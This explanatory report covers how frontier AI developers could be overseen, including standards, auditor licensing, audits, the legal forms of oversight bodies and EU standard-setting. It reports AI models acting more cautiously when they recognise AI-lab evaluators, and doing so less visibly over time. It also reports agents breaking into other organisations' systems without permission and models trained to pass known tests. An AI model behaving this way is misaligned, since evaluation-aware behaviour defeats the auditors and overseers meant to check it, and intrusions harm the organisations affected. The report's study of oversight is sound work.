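# Oversight bodies for AI: setting standards, accrediting auditors and auditing developers

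## What an AI oversight body does

An AI oversight body is an organisation with one or more of four powers over AI developers: setting standards for them, approving the auditors who examine them, auditing them directly and penalising their failures. These are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of December 2026, no single body in the United States holds all four powers over them, and legislators are still deciding who should.

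The powers work in sequence. Someone writes a standard, which is a set of requirements, and someone decides who is fit to audit. An auditor then examines a developer against the standard and reports a conclusion. Finally, someone with influence over the developer, such as a regulator, board member, customer or insurer, reads the report and acts on it.

### One claim, from rule to reader

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, trains a frontier model and announces that it protects the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without Larkfield's safeguards. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, has provisions for setting standards, accrediting auditors and auditing developers, so we can use it to show how Larkfield's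 claim would be checked.

"Protects from theft" is too vague to check. A standard turns it into requirements that an outsider can check, such as that two employees must approve any copy and that an alarm must sound when a very large file leaves the network. Under the draft, Larkfield itself would write many of these requirements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the cybersecurity of its weights. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing (CAISSI in reports of November 2026), would issue voluntary guidelines. Because a company could write itself easy requirements, the auditor would judge whether the framework is good enough as well as whether Larkfield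 follows it.

CAISI would also decide who may audit by licensing private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It could revoke a licence if an auditor materially lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Without licensing, Larkfield could hire the firm that designed its access controls as its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives that conflict as a reason to doubt a favourable report. The point is valid even though Desai has an interest in it as the head of a firm that sells AI audits.

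As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains, Larkfield would then have to give the auditor unredacted material, though it could impose reasonable security rules. The auditor reads access logs, interviews engineers and tries to move a large file out of the building. Suppose the alarms work on the main servers, but a research team keeps a second copy of the weights on machines without alarms. The report would have to state the scope and period of the audit, the material and methods used, any limits on the work, and this deficiency.

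CAISI would receive the report and could order a further audit. The auditor could refer a violation to the attorney general, and fines for breaking the framework rules run up to $1 million a day. If all goes well, Larkfield moves the second copy and the auditor confirms it. Customers and insurers are last in the chain and often see only a summary. A bank that reads "audited" on a sales page learns very little unless it also knows what the requirements were, who approved the auditor, which machines the auditor looked at and whether anyone fixed the fault.

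### Who checks, and what they check

Several of these roles have similar names. A regulator is a public authority that can make binding rules and punish those who break them. A standard-setter writes requirements and is often a private body with no power to enforce them. An auditor examines a company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, which may be mixed. A certifier declares that a product or company meets a standard. In the European Union, notified bodies designated by member states do this for products. An accreditor checks whether an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, and does not examine the company itself. Accreditation is a finding of competence, whereas a licence or designation is a government's legal permission to do the work, for which the government may require accreditation first. One organisation can combine roles, as the Public Company Accounting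 Oversight Board (PCAOB) does by writing standards for the auditors of US listed companies and inspecting those auditors.

Checks also differ by who makes them. If Larkfield's own security team tests the alarms, the check is first-party. If a bank that wants to buy the model sends its engineers, the check is second-party. A third-party check comes from an organisation independent of both. A government laboratory usually qualifies, though its independence is less clear when the same government is buying the model.

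What an audit examines matters as much. An audit of a model gives the system tasks and measures what it does, such as whether it will help a user break into a network. An audit of controls checks whether specific safeguards worked over a set period. An audit of a management system examines the policies, assigned duties and regular reviews a company uses to decide what safeguards it needs and fix the ones that fail. Testing Larkfield's model would not reveal the unguarded second copy of its weights. An audit of the management system might also miss it, since a company can have a sound procedure for finding gaps and still have one it hasn't found. Only an audit of controls that covered the machines holding the copy would reliably find it.

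For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole organisation, including models that a company uses only internally. The proposed audits combine verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, with evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or a company. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information. Some commercial products already examine both companies and their AI systems. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

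### The case for an outside check

The first argument rests on confidentiality. If Larkfield published exactly how it guards its weights, it would help anyone trying to steal them. Developers also hold back details of how a model might assist a biological attack, and they never release some models. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the question by demanding more disclosure. Brundage and colleagues argue that somebody trustworthy has to see the evidence in private and publish a conclusion, which is how financial auditors have long worked.

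The second concerns incentives. A developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release while racing rivals to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. The market does not correct this on its own, because a careless company can make the same public safety claims as a careful one without paying for precautions, and buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay the careful one more.

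Brundage and colleagues point to tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute that uncovered problems which developers fixed before release. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct or promote such assessments, so one would expect them to find these examples persuasive. However, companies often give no adequate public response to serious findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They traced some effect on policy for 40 findings out of a wider group of 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The count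 leaves out faults that companies repaired quietly, so the true rate of response is probably higher. Even so, it shows that the weakness lies in what happens after evaluators report their findings, because almost nobody has the power to make a developer respond.

### The case against

Opponents reply that auditing standards and auditor accreditation are not ready either. Illinois SB 315, which has since become law, requires large frontier developers to commission yearly audits from January 2028. NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the bill. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that the audits would be "theater". The bill called for "generally accepted auditing standards" and competent auditors, but according to the testimony, nobody had written such standards for frontier safety or certified such auditors. The testimony also argued that a term such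 as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" gives an auditor nothing to measure.

People with no stake in defeating the bill share part of this view. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Models can also answer differently depending on who they are told is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was told it was talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious when that person was an employee of an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they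 had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

The measurement objection is stronger for some claims than for others. Security auditors have decades of practice in testing who can copy a file, so they are well equipped to check Larkfield's claim about its weights. They are much less able to check a claim that a model will never deceive its operators. A law that treated both claims as equally auditable would encourage false confidence in the second.

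An AI audit law has given false comfort before. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change much of what employers did. The group warns that a badly designed scheme may protect AI companies more than it protects people.

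NetChoice also argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which would entrench the large ones. This is a weak argument against the Illinois law, because its audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. The argument becomes stronger if customers and insurers begin to expect audits from all developers. Desai, who favours audits, concedes that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

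In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that regulating early may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They favour laws that first make companies disclose their safety practices and give government the means to verify them, so that stricter rules can be based on evidence. NetChoice asked for a similar sequence, with a study of whether the auditors and standards could exist coming before any duty to use them. Both sides therefore accept that the standards have to come early, but they disagree about whether a legal deadline would get them written or merely punish companies because they do not exist.

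### From early proposals to the practice of 2026

Proposals to audit algorithms predate today's AI models. In 2014 the communication scholar Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms for discrimination, using methods from studies in which matched pairs of applicants test landlords and employers. Tutt (2017) went much further in *An FDA for Algorithms*, arguing that criminal law and lawsuits would not cope with the harms of complex algorithms. Tutt proposed that certain classes of algorithm should need approval before sale from a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. For the riskiest uses, such as self-driving cars, Tutt's 2016 summary of the proposal envisaged trials before sale to prove safety and efficacy. A single agency would therefore handle nearly every stage of oversight.

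The United States has nothing of that kind for frontier models. CAISI tests some of them before release with the developers' permission. The accounting firm EY notes that several developers signed voluntary access agreements in May 2026. An executive order in June set up a wider scheme of early access, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

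Private evaluators work under individual contracts, and the developer has considerable say over timing, scope and publication. They can also depend on the developer financially. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. OpenAI paid for the model use the inquiry required, worth about $400,000, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as its risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

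In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promises four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor.

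State legislatures have gone further, each addressing a different part of the oversight process. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement, California's laws on auditor standards and registration, and a Virginia study of how to license IVOs. The table shows the functions of the main existing and proposed bodies, with the PCAOB included for comparison.

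| Body | Sets standards | Approves auditors | Examines developers | Penalises failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI at present | Voluntary guidance | No | Tests models by agreement | No |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act draft | Voluntary guidelines | Licenses IVOs | Evaluates systems; can order extra audits | Revokes IVO licences |
| IVOs under the same draft | No | No | Audit large frontier developers | No; can refer violations to attorneys general |
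| External auditors under the White House accord | No; signatories develop standards together | No one does | Assess whether controls work | No; report to a board committee |
| State of Illinois (SB 315) | No audit standard of its own | No licensing | Requires private audits | Civil penalties up to $3 million |
| State of California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Convenes groups to write standards for IVOs | Certifies IVOs; registers auditors | Leaves audits to private firms | Bars unregistered auditors |
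| EU notified bodies | No | No; member states designate them | Assess and certify products | Can withdraw a certificate |
| PCAOB (financial audit) | Standards for auditors | Registers audit firms | No; inspects the auditors | Sanctions auditors |

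## The legal form of the body and who controls it

People who appoint an oversight body's leaders, fund it or approve its rules can influence what it finds. If an industry gains enough of this influence, the body may come to serve that industry, which is known as regulatory capture. Politicians can capture a body too, for instance by dismissing a director who publishes an unwelcome test result. A body's legal form largely determines how exposed it is to pressure from industry and from politicians.

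The table compares five forms, from the least government control to the most, with a US example of each.

| Form | Who appoints and removes leaders | Who pays | Who approves rules | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments with no body (White House accord) | No one; each company runs its own checks | Each company | The companies, by agreement | Companies judge their own compliance |
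| Industry self-regulator (FINRA) | Member firms elect part of the board, which picks the chief executive | Member firms | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Members' influence over the board |
| Private board under public supervision (PCAOB) | SEC appoints members and can remove them at will | Listed companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | SEC | Political turnover at the SEC; reliance on industry expertise |
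| Independent commission (Federal Trade Commission) | President nominates, Senate confirms; protection from removal is now weak | Congress, sometimes through industry fees | Commissioners vote; since 2025 the White House reviews major rules | Dismissal by the president; later jobs in industry |
| Unit inside a ministry (CAISSI) | The minister or a senior official | Congress, through the ministry's budget | The ministry | Political orders; reliance on companies for access |

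### Voluntary commitments with no body

The main US example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has published the text. Mascellino reports that, under the first of the accord's four layers of control, companies should monitor their models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

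The companies make all appointments under the accord, including those of the auditors. The board committee that receives the findings must be independent, but this is a weaker safeguard where one person controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds most of its voting power and can therefore replace the directors who check the company.

The companies will also write the rules, since they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu notes that this vague reference leaves room for a tougher federal regime. Until then, the accord relies on reputation. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated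 Press report from November.

Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favour them. The criticism still holds, because a signatory could hire a friendly consultant and claim to have complied, and no one would have the authority to reject the claim.

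The best argument for the accord is speed. Six rivals agreed on a common structure within weeks of a series of alarming incidents, whereas legislation might have taken years, but they can abandon the accord just as quickly.

### An industry that regulates itself

A self-regulator can punish its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes rules for US securities brokers, examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. A firm that dislikes a penalty therefore cannot resign and carry on trading.

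Member firms pay for FINRA through fees and elect part of its board. FINRA's bylaws limit their influence by requiring more board members from outside the industry than from within it. The SEC, the federal commission that regulates securities markets, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. It can also remove FINRA officials who abuse their authority or who, without good reason, fail to enforce the rules.

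These safeguards have not always been enough. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board examined why the organisation had missed the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. It found that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources that Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. Madoff had once sat on that predecessor's board. Industry capture appears to be part of the explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the SEC also missed Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated tips.

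Courts have also limited a private organisation's power to punish on its own authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have closed the firm before any government official had considered the case. An AI self-regulator that could stop a company from releasing models would face the same objection.

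The nearest thing to FINRA in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. No law requires developers to join, and the forum cannot fine them. Congress could change both, but the small number of developers would remain a problem. FINRA can lose any one member with little effect on its income or its elections. A frontier AI self-regulator might have half a dozen large members, each paying a substantial share of the budget and having a direct interest in the rules for its next model.

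Competition law is a further difficulty, because rivals that jointly decide which models may go on sale may be restraining trade as well as protecting the public. Securities firms have some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises their collective rules. AI companies would want similar supervision, which would bring them closer to the arrangement Congress chose for auditors.

### A private board under public supervision

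American accountants also regulated themselves until the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the profession does not control it.

The SEC appoints the board's five members, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and approves the board's budget and rules. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants, so accountants can never form a majority. Most of the board's funding comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot cut that funding after a bad inspection. A similar board for AI could charge every frontier developer a fee, and Larkfield,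 the invented developer from the previous section, would have to pay it whatever the board concluded about its security.

A former board member, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this arrangement gives the PCAOB "a virtually unlimited budget with minimal oversight". The PCAOB can levy fees on more than 8,400 companies, and its budget rose by 40% between 2022 and 2025. By 2025 it was spending more than the federal regulator of the derivatives market, although it oversees only about 1,500 audit firms. The chair is also chief executive and the only member who can call a board meeting, which makes it hard for the other members to act as a check.

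The budget grew fast, but it was not "unlimited", because the SEC approved each increase and could have refused it. The limit depends on who runs the SEC, and the board adopted a 9% cut for 2026 after the SEC's leadership changed.

The former board member also complains that the staff who write standards mostly lack recent experience of auditing public companies, and that the board has given auditors no substantive guidance on using AI. The former member proposes that a group of practising accountants, free of conflicts of interest, draft standards for the board to consider. The rules that keep the profession from controlling the board also keep out people who know the work. This problem would be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier training work for the developers or own shares in them. A body set up as a private corporation would have an advantage in recruiting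 them, since it can offer higher salaries than the civil service.

The board's independence from politicians has been harder to protect. Sarbanes–Oxley originally allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause. The Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group, and a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticised challenged this restriction in court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection left the president unable to hold the board to account. The Court struck down the board members' protection but let the PCAOB continue.

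Since then, the SEC has been able to replace board members whenever it wants. In 2021, after President Biden took office, it removed the chairman, William Duhnke. In July 2025, under President Trump, the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the new SEC chairman. In January 2026 the SEC appointed three new members and a new chairman, Jim Logothetis, a retired partner who spent his career at EY, one of the largest audit firms the board regulates. His appointment brings in the expertise that critics said was missing, but it is also a reason to watch for industry influence.

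In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its duties to the SEC. Senators dropped the provision after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that it did not qualify for the fast-track process that budget bills use. The former board member still favours a transfer within three years, because the work would then depend on funding approved by Congress and follow the procedures that bind federal agencies. But Congress could then cut the money for inspections in any year, which the fees were meant to prevent.

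This form is fairly safe from constitutional challenge as long as a government agency keeps the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy that companies fund through compulsory charges, which a private non-profit helps calculate. The Court reasoned that the federal regulator remained in control. A private AI board could probably charge fees and draft standards on the same terms, though it would then be about as independent as the agency above it.

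### An independent commission

Proposals for a dedicated AI agency would put a public authority directly in charge of oversight. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

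Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already asked senators to create a licensing agency that year. His support made some critics more suspicious, because a company that can easily afford a licence may benefit when smaller rivals cannot. This is a real risk, but a high threshold for needing a licence would reduce it by exempting smaller developers.

The idea has since lost support in Washington. A 2025 bill from Blumenthal and Hawley to make testing of advanced models compulsory would place the programme in the Department of Energy. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in an AI policy database, describes an administration proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. California legislators also dropped a commission from SB 813, the state's law on private AI auditors.

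The traditional argument for a commission is that no single official controls it. The president nominates several members for staggered terms, the Senate confirms them, and the law often limits how many can belong to one party. Congress usually funds the commission, though it can recover the cost from industry, as it does through the fees the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor operators. Commissioners vote on rules in public, and those who disagree can publish their reasons.

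This design used to depend on protecting members from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy disagreements. The Court has since narrowed that rule considerably. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and described the 1935 ruling as covering multi-member expert bodies without substantial executive power. In 2025, it let President Trump's dismissals of members of the National Labor Relations Board, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Trade Commission take effect while the members' lawsuits continued. It suggested that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unusual structure and history.

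A new AI commission would be unlikely to qualify for whatever remains of the exception. If it licensed models, investigated developers and imposed fines, it would exercise executive power on almost any definition. Anyone drafting a federal bill should therefore assume that the president could dismiss the commission's members at will. This part of constitutional law does not bind the states, so California could give its own commissioners protection from dismissal that Congress may be unable to offer.

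Dismissals can also stop a commission from working. After Trump removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases. If the same happened to a body that had to approve new models before launch, those models would be held up, and developers would have a strong argument for bypassing it.

A commission would still offer somewhat more protection than a single director, because a president who wanted a different result would have to replace several people, and the Senate would have to confirm their permanent successors. Congress could also write other protections into law, such as a duty to publish test results and the reasons for each decision. These would make political interference easier to see, though they would not stop a dismissal.

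### A unit inside a ministry

For now, a small unit in the Commerce Department is responsible for federal testing of frontier models. The department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

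The second renaming apparently followed from Trump's preferred vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. Neither renaming needed an act of Congress, which shows how easily an administration can reshape such a body.

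The centre's leadership has changed just as easily. According to ABC News, a new director arrived in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which is also part of a ministry.

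Control has meanwhile been moving towards the White House. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time the director was fired. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials and The Information on officials it did not name, so the details are uncertain, but both accounts describe a shift towards the White House.

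These changes were part of a wider reorganisation. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton also leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and more money than its current $10 million a year. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders have little way of telling whether this has happened, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members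 of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

The companies can also put pressure on the centre, since it tests models only with their agreement and depends on their technical knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would develop evaluation methods "in conjunction with the firms being measured". Some cooperation is unavoidable, because the developers know their models best. But a company that helps design its own test can keep it from probing the model's weaknesses, and a unit with a small budget and no permanent director would find it hard to object.

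There is still a good case for keeping model testing inside government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that federal agencies have classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no private company can match. An evaluator checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs some of that knowledge, and a private board or a new commission would have to get it from those agencies.

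Other units inside ministries have become effective regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets compulsory safety standards. The Food and Drug Administration, the model for Tutt's proposed algorithm agency, belongs to the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. Both have suffered political interference, but detailed laws give them duties and powers that a minister cannot simply withdraw.

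CAISSI has no comparable powers over developers. If Congress gave it the licensing role described in the draft Great American AI Act while CAISSI's leaders still answered to the White House, the president's staff would gain influence over who may audit Larkfield and which auditors lose their licences.

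## Writing the standards that AI is judged against

Any oversight body needs a written standard before it can find that a developer has fallen short. Private committees of engineers, companies and consumer groups, rather than governments, usually write the technical detail. A legislature or regulator then decides how much legal force the standard should have.

### From request to legal effect

The EU's first standard for its AI Act, EN 18286, shows the usual stages. In May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a mandate for standards to support it. The mandate went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Experts appointed by the national bodies wrote the draft in a joint committee called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC then held a public enquiry, in which outsiders could comment. According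 to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

After that vote, the Commission still had to check EN 18286 against the Act and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before the standard had any special legal status. It took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). CEN reviews its standards at least every five years. The European Parliament or a member state can object sooner, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

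The United States relies more on voluntary standards. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have CAISI help develop voluntary standards for testing AI but would give it no new power to enforce them. A developer could ignore such a standard unless a customer, an insurer or a court took it into account.

### Process, performance and outcomes

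EN 18286 is a process standard, meaning that it sets out how a company should organise its work. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement. These companies need procedures for governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life.

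A performance standard sets a figure and a way to measure it. For example, US federal guidelines on digital identity allow face recognition and other biometric checks to wrongly match a stranger no more than once in 10,000 attempts. An outcome standard specifies the result the public should experience and lets the company choose the method. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

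Process requirements are the easiest to write and audit, and they stay usable as the technology changes, but they reveal the least about the product. Performance figures reveal more, but only about what the test measures, and a developer can train a model to pass a test it knows. Outcome requirements come closest to what the public cares about, but they need data on outcomes. A regulator can collect such data on car crashes per million miles, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen before judging whether a system is safe. Standards for the most serious AI risks will therefore have to rely mostly on process and performance.

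### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires a company's leaders to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems affect individuals and society. The company must also monitor the results, run internal audits and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and a company can leave out any of them if it justifies the omission in writing.

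An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually lasts three years, and the certifier, which must itself meet ISO/IEC 42006, carries out yearly checks. Neither standard limits what a model may do. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds that its model sometimes helps users plan cyberattacks. It records the risk and adds a filter, and a senior manager accepts the risk that remains. Larkfield could meet ISO/IEC 42001 even if the filter stopped only half the attempts, because the standard sets no minimum. The certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, so Larkfield could have its customer chat service certified and leave out the research machines that hold the unguarded copy of its weights.

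Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate in January 2025. Its models later entered other organisations' systems without permission. The certifier was not testing whether they would do that, so this does not mean the certifier made a mistake. The certificate is useful evidence that a company has made people responsible for AI risks and keeps records of their decisions, but it is not a safety rating.

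The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable even as a management standard, so JTC 21 had to produce a European one. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

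### Europe's late standards

The AI Act states its requirements broadly. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. A company may choose another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the Act. For biometric systems, following the standards in full also lets a company assess itself instead of hiring a notified body.

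The EU has used this method for product safety since 1985. The consumer federation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), counts more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but considers the system ill-equipped for the risks of AI. The table shows how the AI timetable has slipped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission extends the missed deadline to August 2025 |
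| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed the new deadline, adopt emergency measures |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU's digital omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk AI |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| May 2027 | Planned publication of the logging standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
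| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures under which a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the final vote, and any comments would be held over for the next version. This saves months, but an objection raised at the enquiry would not change the first version to gain legal force.

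The measures were supposed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only EN 18286, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. CEN and CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*) reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after adoption. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to use it before the first high-risk rules apply.

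The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which set the new dates, gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the obligations once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the later dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around but which apply even if the standards aren't ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only postpone the underlying problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

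The European record offers evidence both for and against NetChoice's argument that standards should exist before any duty to use them. The standards were not ready by the legal deadline, so legislators moved it. But the approaching deadline led CEN and CENELEC to speed up their work, and the first standard followed nine months later. Without a deadline, a committee might have taken even longer.

### Who settles questions of rights

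Some of the missing detail is political. If Larkfield sold a tool for ranking job applicants, a standard on bias might specify how much more often the tool may reject women than men, and whether to compare all applicants or only qualified ones. Engineers can measure these gaps, but their training does not cover how large a gap is acceptable. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would arguably happen in standards committees.

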